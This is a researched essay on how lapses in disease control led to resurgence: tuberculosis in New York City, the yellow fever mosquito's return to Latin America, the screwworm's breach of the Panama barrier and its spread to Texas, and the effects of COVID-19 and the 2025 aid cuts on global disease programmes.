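*Resurgent tuberculosis in New York City* (Brudney and Dobkin, 1991) examined how the weakened service worked in practice by following 224 consecutive tuberculosis patients admitted to a large public hospital in the first nine months of 1988. It recorded their health, housing and drug use. The hospital sent 178 of them home on treatment and lost track of 89 per cent of those before they had finished it. Within a year, 48 of the 178 were back in hospital with confirmed active disease. The hospital discharged 40 of these 48 patients, again on treatment, and lost track of at least 35 of them a second time.

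These patients were unusually hard to follow. About two-thirds were homeless or had unstable housing, and a similar share injected drugs or used crack cocaine. Hayward and Coker (2000), in *Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London*, report that 40 per cent of patients across the city failed to complete treatment in 1989, so the 89 per cent figure describes one hospital, not New York as a whole. Brudney and Dobkin also had no comparison group from before the cuts. But their results count against the explanation that illness from HIV led patients to abandon treatment, because half the patients had HIV and those who had developed AIDS or a related illness were less likely than the others to do so.

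### The epidemic and the resistant strains

Cases rose by 139 per cent between 1984 and 1992. In central Harlem the annual rate climbed from 79 per 100,000 people in 1980 to 170 in 1989. In the early 1990s, according to Hayward and Coker, 26 per cent of patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis had bacteria resistant to isoniazid, and 19 per cent had multidrug-resistant disease. New York had 3 per cent of the country's population but 61 per cent of its multidrug-resistant cases in the first quarter of 1991, Salfinger (2012) notes in *Global Tuberculosis Control*.

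Interrupted treatment helped create these strains, as did doctors who prescribed too few drugs. But most of the later patients probably caught a strain that was already resistant. Hayward and Coker attribute the "explosive rise" mainly to spread among HIV patients in hospitals, which had too few isolation rooms. They cite a genetic study of bacteria from 344 patients in April 1991, in which 37 per cent of all patients, and 53 per cent of those with multidrug-resistant disease, had a strain that matched another patient's, a sign of recent spread.

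A partly maintained programme can therefore leave a threat that is harder to control than the original. Someone who gets no treatment spreads bacteria that the standard drugs still kill, but someone who gets half a course may spread bacteria that resist them. In the malaria programmes, resistance resulted partly from sustained control, because mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides that sprayers had used for years. In New York it resulted partly from the lapse, and restoring the old effort would no longer have been enough. This is an argument against cutting supervision while continuing to hand out the drugs, but not for withholding treatment, since even an incomplete course cures some patients and untreated tuberculosis often kills.

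### How much the cuts can explain

The timing fits more than one explanation. Dividing the 1992 peak by the rise since 1984 gives about 1,600 cases for 1984, hardly more than in 1980, so cases stayed nearly level for several years after the worst cuts and then rose sharply. A slow build-up of half-treated patients could explain the delay, but so could HIV, which was spreading through the city in those years and makes a latent infection much more likely to turn into disease. Early in the epidemic, 38 per cent of patients with confirmed tuberculosis were known to have HIV. The start of the rise is also uncertain, because in 1978 the city began counting people as new cases if they fell ill again a year or more after an earlier bout.

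Crowding helped the bacteria spread. New York had about 86,000 homeless people in 1990, and by 1992 they accounted for up to a quarter of its cases. Tuberculosis also spread in the state's prisons. Immigration is a weaker explanation for this epidemic, because immigrants made up only about 28 per cent of cases in 1993–94 and their numbers were still rising when the city's total began to fall.

Some of these causes may themselves be partly due to the budget cuts. Freudenberg, Fahs and colleagues (2006) argue in *The impact of New York City's 1975 fiscal crisis* that cuts to health, social and public safety services worsened living conditions for poor New Yorkers, and that this contributed to the epidemics of tuberculosis, HIV and homicide together. If they are right, treating homelessness as a competing explanation understates the effect of the cuts.

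The best evidence that the weak service mattered comes from the recovery. Between 1992 and 1994, cases fell by more than 20 per cent among homeless people and among people with HIV, although homelessness and HIV persisted and effective combination drugs for HIV arrived only in 1996. A strong programme could evidently contain tuberculosis under those conditions. Most likely, HIV and crowding would have caused some increase anyway, and the lack of follow-up led to more cases and more drug resistance. Nobody has established how many cases the cuts caused, and the number can't be inferred from the recovery because the new programme went well beyond restoring the old one.

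### Watching patients take their pills

Officials recognized the need for action in 1987 but had no clear plan until 1992. The city, state and federal governments then contributed money. The main change was directly observed treatment, in which a health worker watches the patient swallow each dose. Enrolment grew from fewer than 100 patients to nearly 1,300 by 1994. Hospitals also improved infection control, and by 1997 the city had 400 isolation rooms with negative air pressure, which keeps contaminated air from flowing into corridors. The health department could detain patients who refused treatment, but it used this power much less once it offered incentives and more flexible appointments.

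Frieden, Fujiwara and colleagues (1995), in *Tuberculosis in New York City*, found that reported cases fell by 21 per cent from 1992 to 1994. They checked the surveillance system and found very few unreported cases, so under-reporting did not explain the fall. They inferred its cause from which groups improved. Cases fell among homeless people, people with HIV and patients with multidrug-resistant disease, groups whose infections were usually recent. Cases rose among elderly and foreign-born people, who had mostly been infected many years earlier. A programme that prevents new infections should produce this pattern, because it cannot undo old ones.

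Frieden and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to better completion of treatment and wider use of directly observed therapy, and think infection control in hospitals, shelters and jails likely contributed too. All of these expanded at about the same time, so their effects cannot be separated in the data. Observation alone does not guarantee success. Relias Media's *Not every TB patient needs directly observed therapy to comply* reports that completion rates in Washington, DC, fell even as the city observed more patients. In Newark, New Jersey, Reichman considered it vital that a nurse manage each case and lead the team.

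By 1998 the city's cases were down 59 per cent from their peak, and multidrug-resistant cases were down 91 per cent. The reservoir of latent infection lasted longer. *Latent Tuberculosis and Active Tuberculosis Disease Rates among the Homeless* (McAdam, Bucher and colleagues, 2009) covers eight large shelters and drop-in centres. The rate of active disease there fell from 1,502 per 100,000 people in 1992 to zero in 2006, but 31 per cent of those tested in 2006 still had a latent infection.

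### What the city saved and what it later spent

Freudenberg and colleagues estimate that the budget cuts of the fiscal crisis saved $10 billion, while controlling the epidemics that followed cost more than $50 billion in 2004 dollars. (Tschampl (2021) quotes the $50 billion figure, but the copy of the abstract on EconPapers, an economics index, gives $59 billion.) The comparison is of little use for judging tuberculosis alone, because the cost also covers HIV and homicide, and the saving covers every service the city cut. It also treats epidemics that the cuts worsened as though the cuts had caused them outright.

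Hayward and Coker put the cost of the epidemic at more than $1 billion by 1995 for tuberculosis alone. No published figure for the savings from the earlier spending cuts is as clear, but they can be roughly estimated. Annual spending in 1978 was about $16 million below its earlier level. If that gap had stayed the same from 1979 to 1992, the cuts would have saved about $220 million, less than a quarter of the cost of the epidemic. If the earlier budget had instead kept pace with inflation while actual spending stayed at its 1978 level, the cuts would have saved about $1 billion, roughly equal to the cost.

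The truth is probably somewhere in between, because a city with fewer patients and fewer hospital beds would not have needed its full old budget. Some of the $1 billion also went toward cases that HIV would have caused anyway, but the sum does not include any value for the illness and deaths. The popular claim that New York saved a little money and then had to spend far more may be right, but these figures do not prove it.

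The case for paying outreach workers to follow up patients is much stronger. *Directly observed therapy for tuberculosis* calculates that a worker who prevented two hospital admissions, at an average of $15,200 each, would save enough to cover their salary. Treating one patient with multidrug-resistant disease cost about $200,000. The article adds that the same sum would pay for observing 700 patients, but that is less than $300 each, which looks too low for months of visits. Even at ten times that price, preventing one resistant case would save enough to observe about 70 patients.

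### Cases and staffing since 2020

The city's count reached a low of 444 in 2020, partly because people avoided medical care during the pandemic. It then rose to 832 in 2024 and fell to 743 in 2025. The national total fell slightly, from 10,395 cases in 2024 to a provisional 10,260 in 2025, according to the CDC's *2025 Provisional TB Data Report Release*. Los Angeles County had 554 cases in 2025, its highest number since 2016, according to Random Lengths News' *World TB Day* (2026).

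New York's tuberculosis cases fell by 89 in 2025. People who had been in the United States for less than a year accounted for 84 of the 89, as cases in that group fell from 120 to 36. Fewer arrivals may explain much of that decline. The head of the city's tuberculosis bureau also worries that some residents are avoiding care because of its cost or their immigration status. If so, some people who are ill are not being counted or treated.

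New York's tuberculosis service has been short of staff in recent years. Healthbeat's *Tuberculosis is on the rise in NYC. Here's why* (2025) reports that 20 per cent of the city's budgeted tuberculosis posts were vacant in the 2023 fiscal year and 16 per cent in 2024. In early 2025 the federal government dismissed seven CDC employees who worked in the city's health department, some of them on tuberculosis cases. In citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Schulman questions DOHMH on tuberculosis funding and cases* (2025), a council member noted that the city's May budget plan included an extra $7.2 million and 79 posts, but only for the 2026 fiscal year. In September the mayor's management report for the year to June 2025 linked staff shortages to reduced capacity to control tuberculosis, according to City & State (2025).

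Treatment Action Group (2018), which campaigns for tuberculosis funding, warned that New York was repeating its underfunding of the 1980s. It calculated that inflation-adjusted funding per case had fallen from $54,850 in 2007 to $23,980. Since cases had also declined, total funding must have shrunk by about 70 per cent. Yet the number of cases kept falling, from 909 in 2007 to 553 in 2018, and was only 559 in 2019. Either the city had been spending more than it needed, or the harm was slow to appear.

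Treatment records give earlier warning of a lapse than the case count does, because in the 1980s patients were dropping out of treatment before most of the rise in cases. Recent records show no comparable failure so far. Of the patients counted in 2024, 83 per cent completed treatment and the city lost track of 7 per cent. Health workers now observe most doses by video, which lets patients continue treatment while travelling. In 2025 the city found ten new patients with multidrug-resistant tuberculosis.

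## Return from outside: the yellow fever mosquito and the screwworm

The yellow fever mosquito and the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living flesh, returned to cleared areas from places that nobody had cleared. New York's tuberculosis, by contrast, came back from infections that the city's own residents carried. Health workers had cleared the mosquito from most of mainland Latin America by the mid-1960s, but it had retaken nearly all of that area by the mid-1990s. The screwworm was gone from North and Central America by 2006, then broke through Panama in 2023 and reached Texas in June 2026.

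### A plan to remove every mosquito

*Aedes aegypti*, the yellow fever mosquito, also spreads dengue, a viral fever that can cause fatal bleeding. In the early twentieth century, cities in the Americas got rid of yellow fever by reducing the mosquito to fewer than 5 per cent of houses, which was enough to stop transmission. But the yellow fever virus also circulates among forest monkeys, so anyone infected there could bring it back to a town where the mosquito had recovered.

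Fred Soper, an American doctor who ran Brazil's yellow fever service in the 1930s, thought partial control would always fail in this way. Officials relaxed once urban cases disappeared, and the virus later returned from the countryside, often in explosive epidemics. Stepan (2022), in *Could we/should we eradicate mosquitoes?*, explains that Soper wanted to eliminate the mosquito completely so that towns could stop control for good. This would cost more at first but save money later. The risk was that after years without yellow fever, a city would be full of people with no immunity, and a returning mosquito could do great harm.

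PAHO's member countries adopted the plan in 1947 at Brazil's suggestion, and Soper became the organization's director that year. They called it eradication, though by the 1997 definitions clearing one hemisphere is only elimination, because the mosquito also lives in Africa and Asia. The resolution was about urban yellow fever and did not mention dengue, according to PAHO's 1997 report *The feasibility of eradicating Aedes aegypti in the Americas*. Urban yellow fever was already rare when the campaign began, with only one outbreak in the Americas in the previous 15 years.

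### Inspecting every house

*The Aedes aegypti Eradication Program* (1966), from the Communicable Disease Center (now CDC), describes the breeding habits that shaped the work. A female lays her eggs at the waterline of containers with firm sides, such as tyres, buckets and bird baths, and never in a pool with earth banks. If the water dries up, some eggs survive for a year or more and hatch when the container fills again. The adults are weak fliers and spend their lives near where they hatched.

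Inspectors therefore went from door to door, sampling water and looking for larvae. Where they found any, they treated containers in and around the house with insecticide and came back until the mosquito was gone. As mosquitoes became scarce, inspectors searched for adults and caught them in chloroform tubes. A government could claim success only after a long period of repeat inspections. In Brazil, Soper had supervisors check the inspectors' work and sent special squads to hunt for breeding females hidden in houses. Householders who refused to cooperate could face fines.

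According to PAHO, 18 mainland countries and several Caribbean islands were free of the mosquito by 1962, and only three more countries or territories followed. In *The “Good Neighbor Policy for yellow fever”*, Magalhães and Maio (2022) count 15 certified countries and territories by mid-1962 and 17 by September 1963, with Argentina added in 1965. The counts probably differ because PAHO certified a country only some time after inspectors stopped finding mosquitoes there.

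Clearing the mosquito from the last few infested houses was hard to justify to a finance minister, because transmission had already stopped and the extra work prevented hardly any yellow fever at the time. It was valuable because control work could then end, but only if every neighbouring country cleared the mosquito too.

### Why the United States did not finish

The United States voted for the campaign in 1947 but did little for a decade. It had no yellow fever and no infected forests, and it preferred to rely on the vaccine. In 1956 Mexico asked for the campaign to run on both sides of the border at the same time. When the US surgeon general avoided the question, Mexico suspended its own programme for two years, arguing that it could not stop mosquitoes from crossing.

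Magalhães and Maio say Washington later changed its mind mainly because of the Cold War. After the Cuban Revolution, the US government wanted better relations with Latin American governments, which wanted the United States to deal with its mosquitoes. In September 1963 Mexico received its certificate, and its health secretary presented the surgeon general with "the last two *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes in Mexico", set in plastic. That same month the mosquito reappeared on the Mexican side of the border. Congress then approved $2.8 million of the $5 million the health department had requested.

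Work began in 1964, and by the end of 1965 the programme employed nearly 1,700 people in Florida, Texas, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands. But its crews treated only outdoor breeding sites, because many Americans would not let inspectors into their homes. Three specialists whom PAHO sent to assess the work found no firm evidence that it had cleared the mosquito from any major area.

The government closed the programme after spending $54 million and cancelled the $16 million planned for 1969. At a meeting with Mexico that year, US officials gave three reasons: the cost, people's refusal to admit inspectors, and growing opposition to DDT. David Sencer, CDC's director, had argued that nobody could eradicate the mosquito from the country at a reasonable cost, and that research, surveillance and help during epidemics would be better uses of the money. Most of his staff agreed. They had a reasonable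 case from a purely national point of view, since most of the benefit would have gone to neighbouring countries, which is the incentive problem Barrett describes.

### How the mosquito retook the mainland

The mosquito began returning to cleared countries well before the United States gave up on eradicating it. The table combines dates from Magalhães and Maio, Stepan, and PAHO with the Brazilian history in *Dengue: 30 years of cases in an endemic area*.

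| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| By mid-1962 | The mosquito is back in French Guiana |
| September 1963 | Mexico finds it along the US border |
| Mid-1960s | El Salvador, Colombia and British Guiana report it |
| 1967–1968 | It appears in Belém and São Luís in northern Brazil |
| By 1969 | Panama and Honduras also report it |
| 1973 | Brazil clears itself a second time |
| 1976–1977 | It returns to Brazil, in Salvador and then Rio de Janeiro |
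| 1976 | Only ten countries still count as free |
| Mid-1990s | Only Bermuda, Canada, Chile and Uruguay are free |

Magalhães and Maio describe the mosquito advancing south from Mexico through the Caribbean and Colombia to Brazil, a route that at the time strengthened the case of those who blamed the United States. That route does not fit well with the case of French Guiana, which borders Brazil and was reinfested before Mexico found the mosquito on the US border. PAHO names Cuba, Venezuela and several Caribbean countries as sources along with the United States. Mexico had good reason to complain about its neighbour, but eradicating the mosquito in Texas and Florida would still have left other sources in the Caribbean.

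Meanwhile, programmes in the cleared countries lost political importance, and surveillance gradually declined until it could no longer detect small reinfestations, according to PAHO. Even when one was found, the response was often slow because the programmes were so centralized, although central command had helped to clear the mosquito. Stepan describes governments growing tired of putting so much effort into fighting an insect that had almost disappeared, and *History of Mosquitoborne Diseases in the United States* lists the campaign's apparent success among the reasons for ending it.

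A country that has cleared the mosquito cannot set a date for ending inspections, because the chance that at least one arrival gets through keeps rising for as long as mosquitoes keep arriving. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mosquitoes arrive twice a year and inspectors catch 95 per cent of the arrivals before they spread. Over ten years, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 per cent. If weaker surveillance catches only 80 per cent, the chance is already 59 per cent after two years. Better inspection delays a breach and keeps it small, but only clearing the places the mosquitoes come from can make inspection unnecessary.

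Countries that eliminated malaria could usually contain imported infections because most infected people fell ill and sought treatment. But a few mosquito eggs in a tyre make nobody ill, and the mosquitoes that hatch can breed for months before dengue or yellow fever virus reaches the town.

### Larger cities, used tyres and resistance

Other changes helped the mosquito return. Latin American cities grew quickly, often without reliable water or rubbish collection, so people stored water at home and left containers lying around. *Dengue Reborn* lists bottles, plastic packaging and tyres among the mosquito's modern breeding places. A 1996 PAHO task force noted that the infested area, the urban population and the number of containers at each house were larger than in the 1950s and 1960s.

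Used tyres can carry dry eggs across borders and oceans. *Zika in the United States of America and a Fateful 1969 Decision* (Hotez, 2016) says that the tyre trade probably helped carry the mosquito from the United States into the tropical Americas. PAHO surveyed 28 countries before the task force met and found that only four banned imports of used tyres.

Resistance to insecticides is the strongest rival explanation in the Caribbean. By 1962 health workers had found mosquitoes, first in Trinidad and later in Puerto Rico, that DDT and related chemicals apparently no longer controlled. Most countries had not yet relaxed their surveillance, so a lapse cannot have caused the resistance. These islands might have remained a source of mosquitoes even if every government had kept up its effort.

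Determined work could still succeed on the mainland after resistance had appeared in the Caribbean and the United States had quit. Brazil cleared the mosquito for a second time by 1973, removing it from Belém and São Luís, but it was back in 1976. By then the surrounding countries were also losing their mosquito-free status, so more mosquitoes were reaching Brazil, and from more places.

Mosquitoes kept arriving in the 1960s mainly because neighbouring countries had not cleared them and because of insecticide resistance, and even a fully funded programme would have faced those arrivals. Weak surveillance best explains why small reinfestations became permanent. Urban growth matters more for the later decades, because it made clearing a country much harder the second time. PAHO gave up on eradication in 1985. Brazil began a new eradication programme in 1990, but it failed because of poor coordination,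 according to *Managing and controlling diseases transmitted by Aedes mosquitoes*. No study has measured how much each cause contributed.

### The return of dengue

The mosquito's return spread dengue more than it spread yellow fever. The Americas were almost free of dengue from 1952 to 1965, according to *Dengue: an escalating public health problem in Latin America*, which gives these totals for the decades after the disease re-emerged.

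| Period | Dengue cases in Latin America | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 1,033,417 | about 103,000 |
| 1990s | 2,725,405 | about 273,000 |
| 2000–2007 | 4,759,007 | about 595,000 |

In 2024 PAHO recorded more than 12 million suspected dengue cases in the Americas. Some of the increase since the 1980s reflects larger populations and better reporting, and not every suspected case is dengue. Reported cases of dengue haemorrhagic fever, the severe form that causes bleeding, also rose, from 60 between 1968 and 1980 (about five a year) to 37,030 between 1981 and 1985 (about 7,400 a year).

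Because the 1947 resolution was about yellow fever, it was a poor guide to what governments would lose if they stopped fighting the mosquito. Urban yellow fever was rare and a vaccine existed, so further spending on the mosquito looked wasteful. But the mosquito could also carry dengue, which had no vaccine, and decades later it carried Zika, which causes brain damage in unborn babies. Sencer knew in 1969 that dengue was causing severe epidemics in the Caribbean, but he doubted that eradicating the mosquito was the right answer.

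By 1995 countries in the region were spending about $104 million a year to control dengue, more than half of it in Brazil. After adjusting for inflation, that annual total was a little under half of what the United States spent on its whole failed programme.

### How sterile flies suppress a population

A female screwworm lays her eggs in a wound on a warm-blooded animal, and the maggots burrow into the flesh. An untreated infestation can kill a cow within ten days. The campaign against the fly relied on the fact that females normally mate only once. From the late 1930s, Edward Knipling and Raymond Bushland, two scientists at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), worked out how to use this against the species, an approach called the sterile insect technique. They proposed breeding huge numbers of flies in factories, sterilizing them with radiation and releasing them from aircraft over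 infested land. A wild female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that never hatch.

Its effect depends on the ratio of sterile to wild males. If there are W wild males and S sterile ones, and both kinds compete equally well, the share of females with a fertile mate is W / (W + S). Suppose that without control the population would grow G-fold in each generation. The next generation of wild males is then:

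G × W × W / (W + S)

The population shrinks only if W is smaller than S / (G − 1). With a made-up growth factor of five and nine million sterile males released in each generation, the limit is 2.25 million wild males. The table shows one population that starts below this limit and one that starts above it.

| Generation | Wild males, starting at 1 million | Wild males, starting at 3 million |
|---|---|---|
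| 1 | 500,000 | 3.8 million |
| 2 | 132,000 | 5.5 million |
| 3 | 9,500 | 10.5 million |

The same releases that nearly wipe out the smaller population fail against the larger one. Each sterile male becomes more effective as wild flies become rarer, whereas most other control methods become less efficient when the pest is hard to find. Too many wild flies, however, will swamp the sterile ones. A factory large enough to hold a border may therefore be much too small to recover from a breach. If factory males were only half as successful at mating, the limit in this example would fall to about 1.1 million.

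### From Texas to the Darién

In 1954, the first field trial cleared the Caribbean island of Curaçao of screwworms within four months. USDA then used the method in the United States, which officially became free of the screwworm in 1966. But the fly still survived each winter in Mexico, and it could cross the border on its own or as maggots inside cattle. In 1972 the United States had a severe outbreak. The US and Mexican governments agreed that year to push the fly southwards, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *New World Screwworm* (2025).

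The campaign moved through Mexico and Central America and began releasing sterile flies in Panama in 1998. Panama became officially free of screwworm in 2006. Eastern Panama was a sensible place to stop because the land is far narrower from coast to coast there than along the US–Mexico border. The Darién Gap, a roadless stretch of mountainous rainforest between Panama and Colombia, also kept most cattle from crossing.

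The screwworm remained common in South America, so the campaign had to keep releasing flies over the Darién every week. A wild fly that got through would find mostly sterile mates. Holding this barrier took 20 million sterile pupae a week from a plant that the United States and Panama run jointly, according to APHIS's *New World Screwworm Outbreak in Central America and Mexico*. (APHIS is the USDA service responsible for animal health.)

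A few flies always got past the barrier. Keatts, Guerra and colleagues report in *Illegal cattle trade drives New World Screwworm emergence in wildlife* that Panama averaged 25 cases a year between 2001 and 2022. In 2016 the fly got much farther, reaching the Florida Keys, where it killed at least 135 of about 1,000 endangered Key deer. Releasing sterile flies and treating the deer ended that outbreak, which occurred on a small chain of islands while the Panama barrier was still working.

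### From 25 cases to 6,500 and on to Texas

In 2023 Panama recorded more than 6,500 screwworm cases, about 260 times its usual number. The fly then spread through every country in Central America and reached Mexico in late 2024. The United States suspended imports of Mexican cattle from November 2024 until February 2025, and again in May. In August 2025 Maryland reported a human case, the first in the United States in almost a decade, according to the American Society for Microbiology. In June 2026 inspectors found an infested calf in South Texas, the first US animal case of the outbreak.

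KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) reports that USDA had confirmed 191 infested animals in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by 29 November. The monthly counts show that a quiet period can be misleading. The June and July figure is the total minus the counts for the later months.

| Month in 2026 | Confirmed animal infestations |
|---|---|
| June and July | 44 |
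| August | 4 |
| September | 3 |
| October | 36 |
| November (to the 29th) | 104 |

Screwworm counts were low in August and September, and the response seemed to be working. Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* reports that Sonja Swiger, an entomologist at Texas A&M University, attributes the lull to weather too hot and dry for the fly. Infestations multiplied when temperatures fell in October. USDA had released sterile flies throughout the summer, so no one could tell from the low counts alone whether the releases or the heat had caused them.

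### Was the breach a lapse?

Nobody has established why the barrier failed in 2023, and the proposed causes differ in whether they involve any fall in effort.

The American Society for Microbiology names interruptions in sterile fly production during the COVID-19 pandemic as one likely cause, and Keatts and colleagues also mention trouble producing and releasing flies. Such interruptions would be a forced lapse. The timing is a problem, though. Screwworms leave no immunity behind and can produce a new generation within weeks, so an interruption in 2020 should have led to more cases soon afterwards. The explanation works better if the trouble lasted longer or the fly multiplied unnoticed in the forest before reaching cattle farms.

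The sterile flies may also have become less effective, in which case protection could have weakened even while the plant met its weekly target. This would be an unnoticed lapse if the cause was poor rearing, but a form of resistance if wild females had evolved to avoid factory males. APHIS's *Eradicating New World Screwworm With Sterile Insect Technique* (2026) states that radiation does not impair the males' lifespan, searching or mating, but that temperature, humidity and crowding during rearing affect their quality. Eggs collected in the Darién before and during the breach would provide better evidence. A fall in the share that failed to hatch would mean that fewer wild females were mating with sterile males.

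Migration put more pressure on the barrier. About half a million people walked north through the Darién in 2023, some perhaps with animals. Kurt Duchez of the Wildlife Conservation Society told EcoAméricas, an environmental news service, that migrants, smugglers and the animals with them probably brought the fly across. The timing fits well, but the explanation requires that infested animals made the journey, and the number of people crossing is weak evidence of how many infested animals did. If this was the main cause, the barrier failed because the threat grew rather than because anyone reduced the control effort.

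Cattle smuggling explains the fly's later advance much better than it explains the breach. Smugglers move about 800,000 cattle a year through Central America into Mexico, but the best-documented routes start in Nicaragua, far north of the Darién. The fly travelled about 1,400 miles from southern Panama to southern Mexico in about two years, according to Scientific American's *Flesh-Eating ‘Screwworm’ Parasites Are Headed to the U.S.*, or roughly three kilometres a day in a straight line. Alejandro Zaldívar-Gómez, who has modelled the outbreak, told EcoAméricas that the fly covers less than two kilometres a day on its own. Keatts and colleagues add that new cases often skipped neighbouring districts, as they would if infested animals travelled by truck.

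Late detection probably made the outbreak worse. The Darién is hard to search, and after decades without the fly, most ranchers no longer knew how to recognize or treat it. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization also lists gaps in surveillance and response among the causes. But difficult terrain is not a lapse in control, and investigators would need earlier inspection records to show that surveillance had weakened.

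The evidence that a lapse in control caused the return is therefore weaker for the screwworm than for the mosquito. Nobody has pointed to a deliberate cut in the barrier's releases before 2023. The most plausible explanation is heavier traffic through the Darién together with some loss in the number or quality of sterile flies, but it is unclear which mattered more. Weekly release records and trap counts from 2020 to 2023 would help settle that question.

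### Too few factories for a larger outbreak

The reason for the slow response is easier to establish. Earlier campaigns had used sterile fly plants in Mission, Texas, and in Chiapas, Mexico, but by the time of the breach, the Panama plant was the only one left in North America. It could raise its output from 20 million to about 100 million flies a week, which must have looked like ample spare capacity when Panama had 25 cases a year.

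By late 2026 a second plant, in Mexico, had raised combined output to about 200 million sterile flies a week. That is ten times what the barrier alone had needed, but the screwworm had spread over a much larger area. At the density used in the Darién, that output can cover about ten times the barrier's area, and Texas alone is more than 50 times the size of Darién province. Only part of Texas is infested, so this comparison exaggerates the need there, but the same flies must also protect New Mexico, Arizona, Mexico and Central America.

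Officials have acknowledged the shortage. APHIS said in July 2026 that it was opening more plants to meet current demand, but it gave no weekly target. Sandra Leyendecker, a veterinarian and regional director at the Texas Animal Health Commission, said "we don't have enough sterile flies at this point". USDA moved some releases from Texas to Arizona and New Mexico, and more cases then appeared in South Texas.

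A new plant in Edinburg, Texas, should open in April 2027 at an estimated cost of $600 million, and Leyendecker hopes for an adequate supply of sterile flies by late that year. That would be more than four years after the breach. USDA announced its $21 million conversion of a fruit fly factory in Mexico only in May 2025, when the screwworm was already there. Closing the earlier plants was defensible while the barrier held, because idle factories cost money and the Panama plant could produce five times what the barrier needed. But it left the region with only enough capacity to contain a small outbreak near Panama, and no quick way to produce more.

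### Paying for the barrier or the emergency

USDA's main announced commitments since the breach are $109.8 million in emergency funding for Central America and Mexico, $21 million for the Mexican plant and about $600 million for the Texas plant. These total about $731 million, or $43 million for each of the 17 years between Panama's clearance and the breach. If the barrier cost less than $43 million a year, the commitments already exceed what it cost over that whole period. The region now releases as many flies in one week as the barrier used in ten, which suggests how much larger the task has become.

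This does not prove that a larger barrier budget would have saved money. Extra spending would have helped if the problem was too few sterile flies or poor-quality ones, but less if more infested animals were crossing than any affordable release could contain. The new Texas plant will also remain useful after the outbreak. However, the total leaves out farmers' losses, other governments' spending and the trade that stopped when the United States closed its border to Mexican cattle.

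Keeping the fly out is worth a lot. The American Society for Microbiology cites estimated losses of $3.6 billion a year where the screwworm is endemic. It also cites a joint programme in Costa Rica that cost $41 million and brought benefits of $168 million to $448 million. Driving the fly back may be harder this time because Central America has more cattle than it did before the original campaign, and so more wounds in which flies can lay eggs.

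Some scientists want to eliminate the screwworm in South America instead of holding it back at a barrier. Researchers in Uruguay are trying to develop a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a population because nearly all offspring inherit it, to suppress the fly there. If that succeeded across the continent, Panama could stop releasing flies. But the work is at an early stage, and some of the researchers who support it also warn that people should wipe out a species only in rare and extreme cases. Until the fly is gone from South America, the countries to the north will have to drive it back to the Darién and then keep paying for the barrier.

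## Sudden interruptions: the COVID-19 pandemic and the aid cuts of 2025

Twice since 2020, control of many diseases has weakened at the same time for reasons unrelated to those diseases. The COVID-19 pandemic closed clinics and diverted health workers around the world. In 2025, the United States and other donors abruptly cut aid that paid for much of the work against tuberculosis, malaria and HIV in poorer countries. Both events test the effect of a lapse better than most histories of resurgence, because researchers can count the diseases that did not return as well as those that did.

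The effect of interrupting disease control is hard to isolate in both cases. The pandemic also kept people apart, which slowed some infections, and the aid cuts most affected countries that already had the most disease.

### How the pandemic interrupted control

Governments moved doctors, nurses and laboratory staff to COVID-19 work, and laboratories ran coronavirus tests on machines bought to diagnose tuberculosis. Lockdowns and fear of infection kept patients away from clinics that were still open. In March 2020 WHO advised countries to temporarily suspend mass vaccination campaigns, because the crowds could spread the new virus. Test kits, medicines and bed nets arrived late. The pandemic also interrupted work at the plant that breeds sterile screwworm flies.

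These failures cause harm at different speeds. A child with severe malaria can die within days if no treatment is available. An undiagnosed tuberculosis patient may live for months or years and infect others, who fall ill even later. A child who misses a measles vaccination is in no danger until the virus arrives.

The table compares WHO's estimates from before, during and after the worst disruption. The figures up to 2021 come from reports it published at the time. WHO has since revised some of them, so small differences mean little.

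| Measure | 2019 | Worst pandemic year | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children given a first measles dose | 86% | 81% (2021) | 84% (2025) |
| Tuberculosis patients diagnosed | 7.1 million | 5.8 million (2020) | 8.4 million (2025) |
| Tuberculosis deaths | 1.4 million | 1.6 million (2021) | 1.13 million (2025) |
| Malaria cases | 227 million | 241 million (2020) | 282 million (2024) |
| Malaria deaths | 558,000 | 627,000 (2020) | 610,000 (2024) |

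WHO and UNICEF also estimated that 25 million children missed at least one dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in 2021, six million more than in 2019. WHO attributed about two-thirds of the 69,000 extra malaria deaths in 2020 to disrupted services.

### Early forecasts and what followed

In April 2020 WHO published a worst-case forecast of 769,000 malaria deaths that year in sub-Saharan Africa, about twice the number in 2018. It assumed that every bed-net campaign would stop and that access to malaria medicines would fall by three-quarters, which did not happen. By the end of the year countries had delivered almost three-quarters of the nets they had planned to distribute, though often late. Malaria deaths worldwide rose by about 12 per cent. The warning may have helped persuade countries to go ahead with their campaigns, and so helped prevent some of the deaths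 it forecast.

The tuberculosis forecast held up better. In May 2020 the Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance, estimated that a three-month lockdown followed by a ten-month recovery would cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths between 2020 and 2025. WHO later put the excess at almost half a million by the end of 2022. The two figures are of the same order of magnitude, though they cover different periods and WHO's is also modelled, as the gap between estimated deaths and the pre-pandemic trend. Health workers could still deliver mosquito nets a few months late, but tuberculosis patients who went undiagnosed for those months had already infected other people.

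Restrictions on contact during the pandemic suppressed measles, as they did respiratory syncytial virus, but the number of unvaccinated children grew. Measles therefore did most of its harm later. WHO and CDC estimated that measles deaths rose by 43 per cent between 2021 and 2022.

### What had recovered by 2025

Tuberculosis services have recovered, and more patients now get a diagnosis than before the pandemic. Deaths in 2025 were 35 per cent below their 2015 level, a reduction that WHO had aimed to reach by 2020. The rate of new cases has fallen more slowly, to 129 per 100,000 people in 2025. It fell by 1.6 per cent in the last year and by 14 per cent over the decade, against a ten-year target of 50 per cent, according to *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026).

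The recovery in measles vaccination is incomplete. Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026) reports that 84 per cent of children received a first dose in 2025 and 77 per cent received a second. In low-income countries, the shares were 69 and 57 per cent. dpa-AFX's *Measles Deaths At Historic Low, WHO Says* (2026) reports that coverage in the Americas was above 90 per cent before the pandemic and has fallen since.

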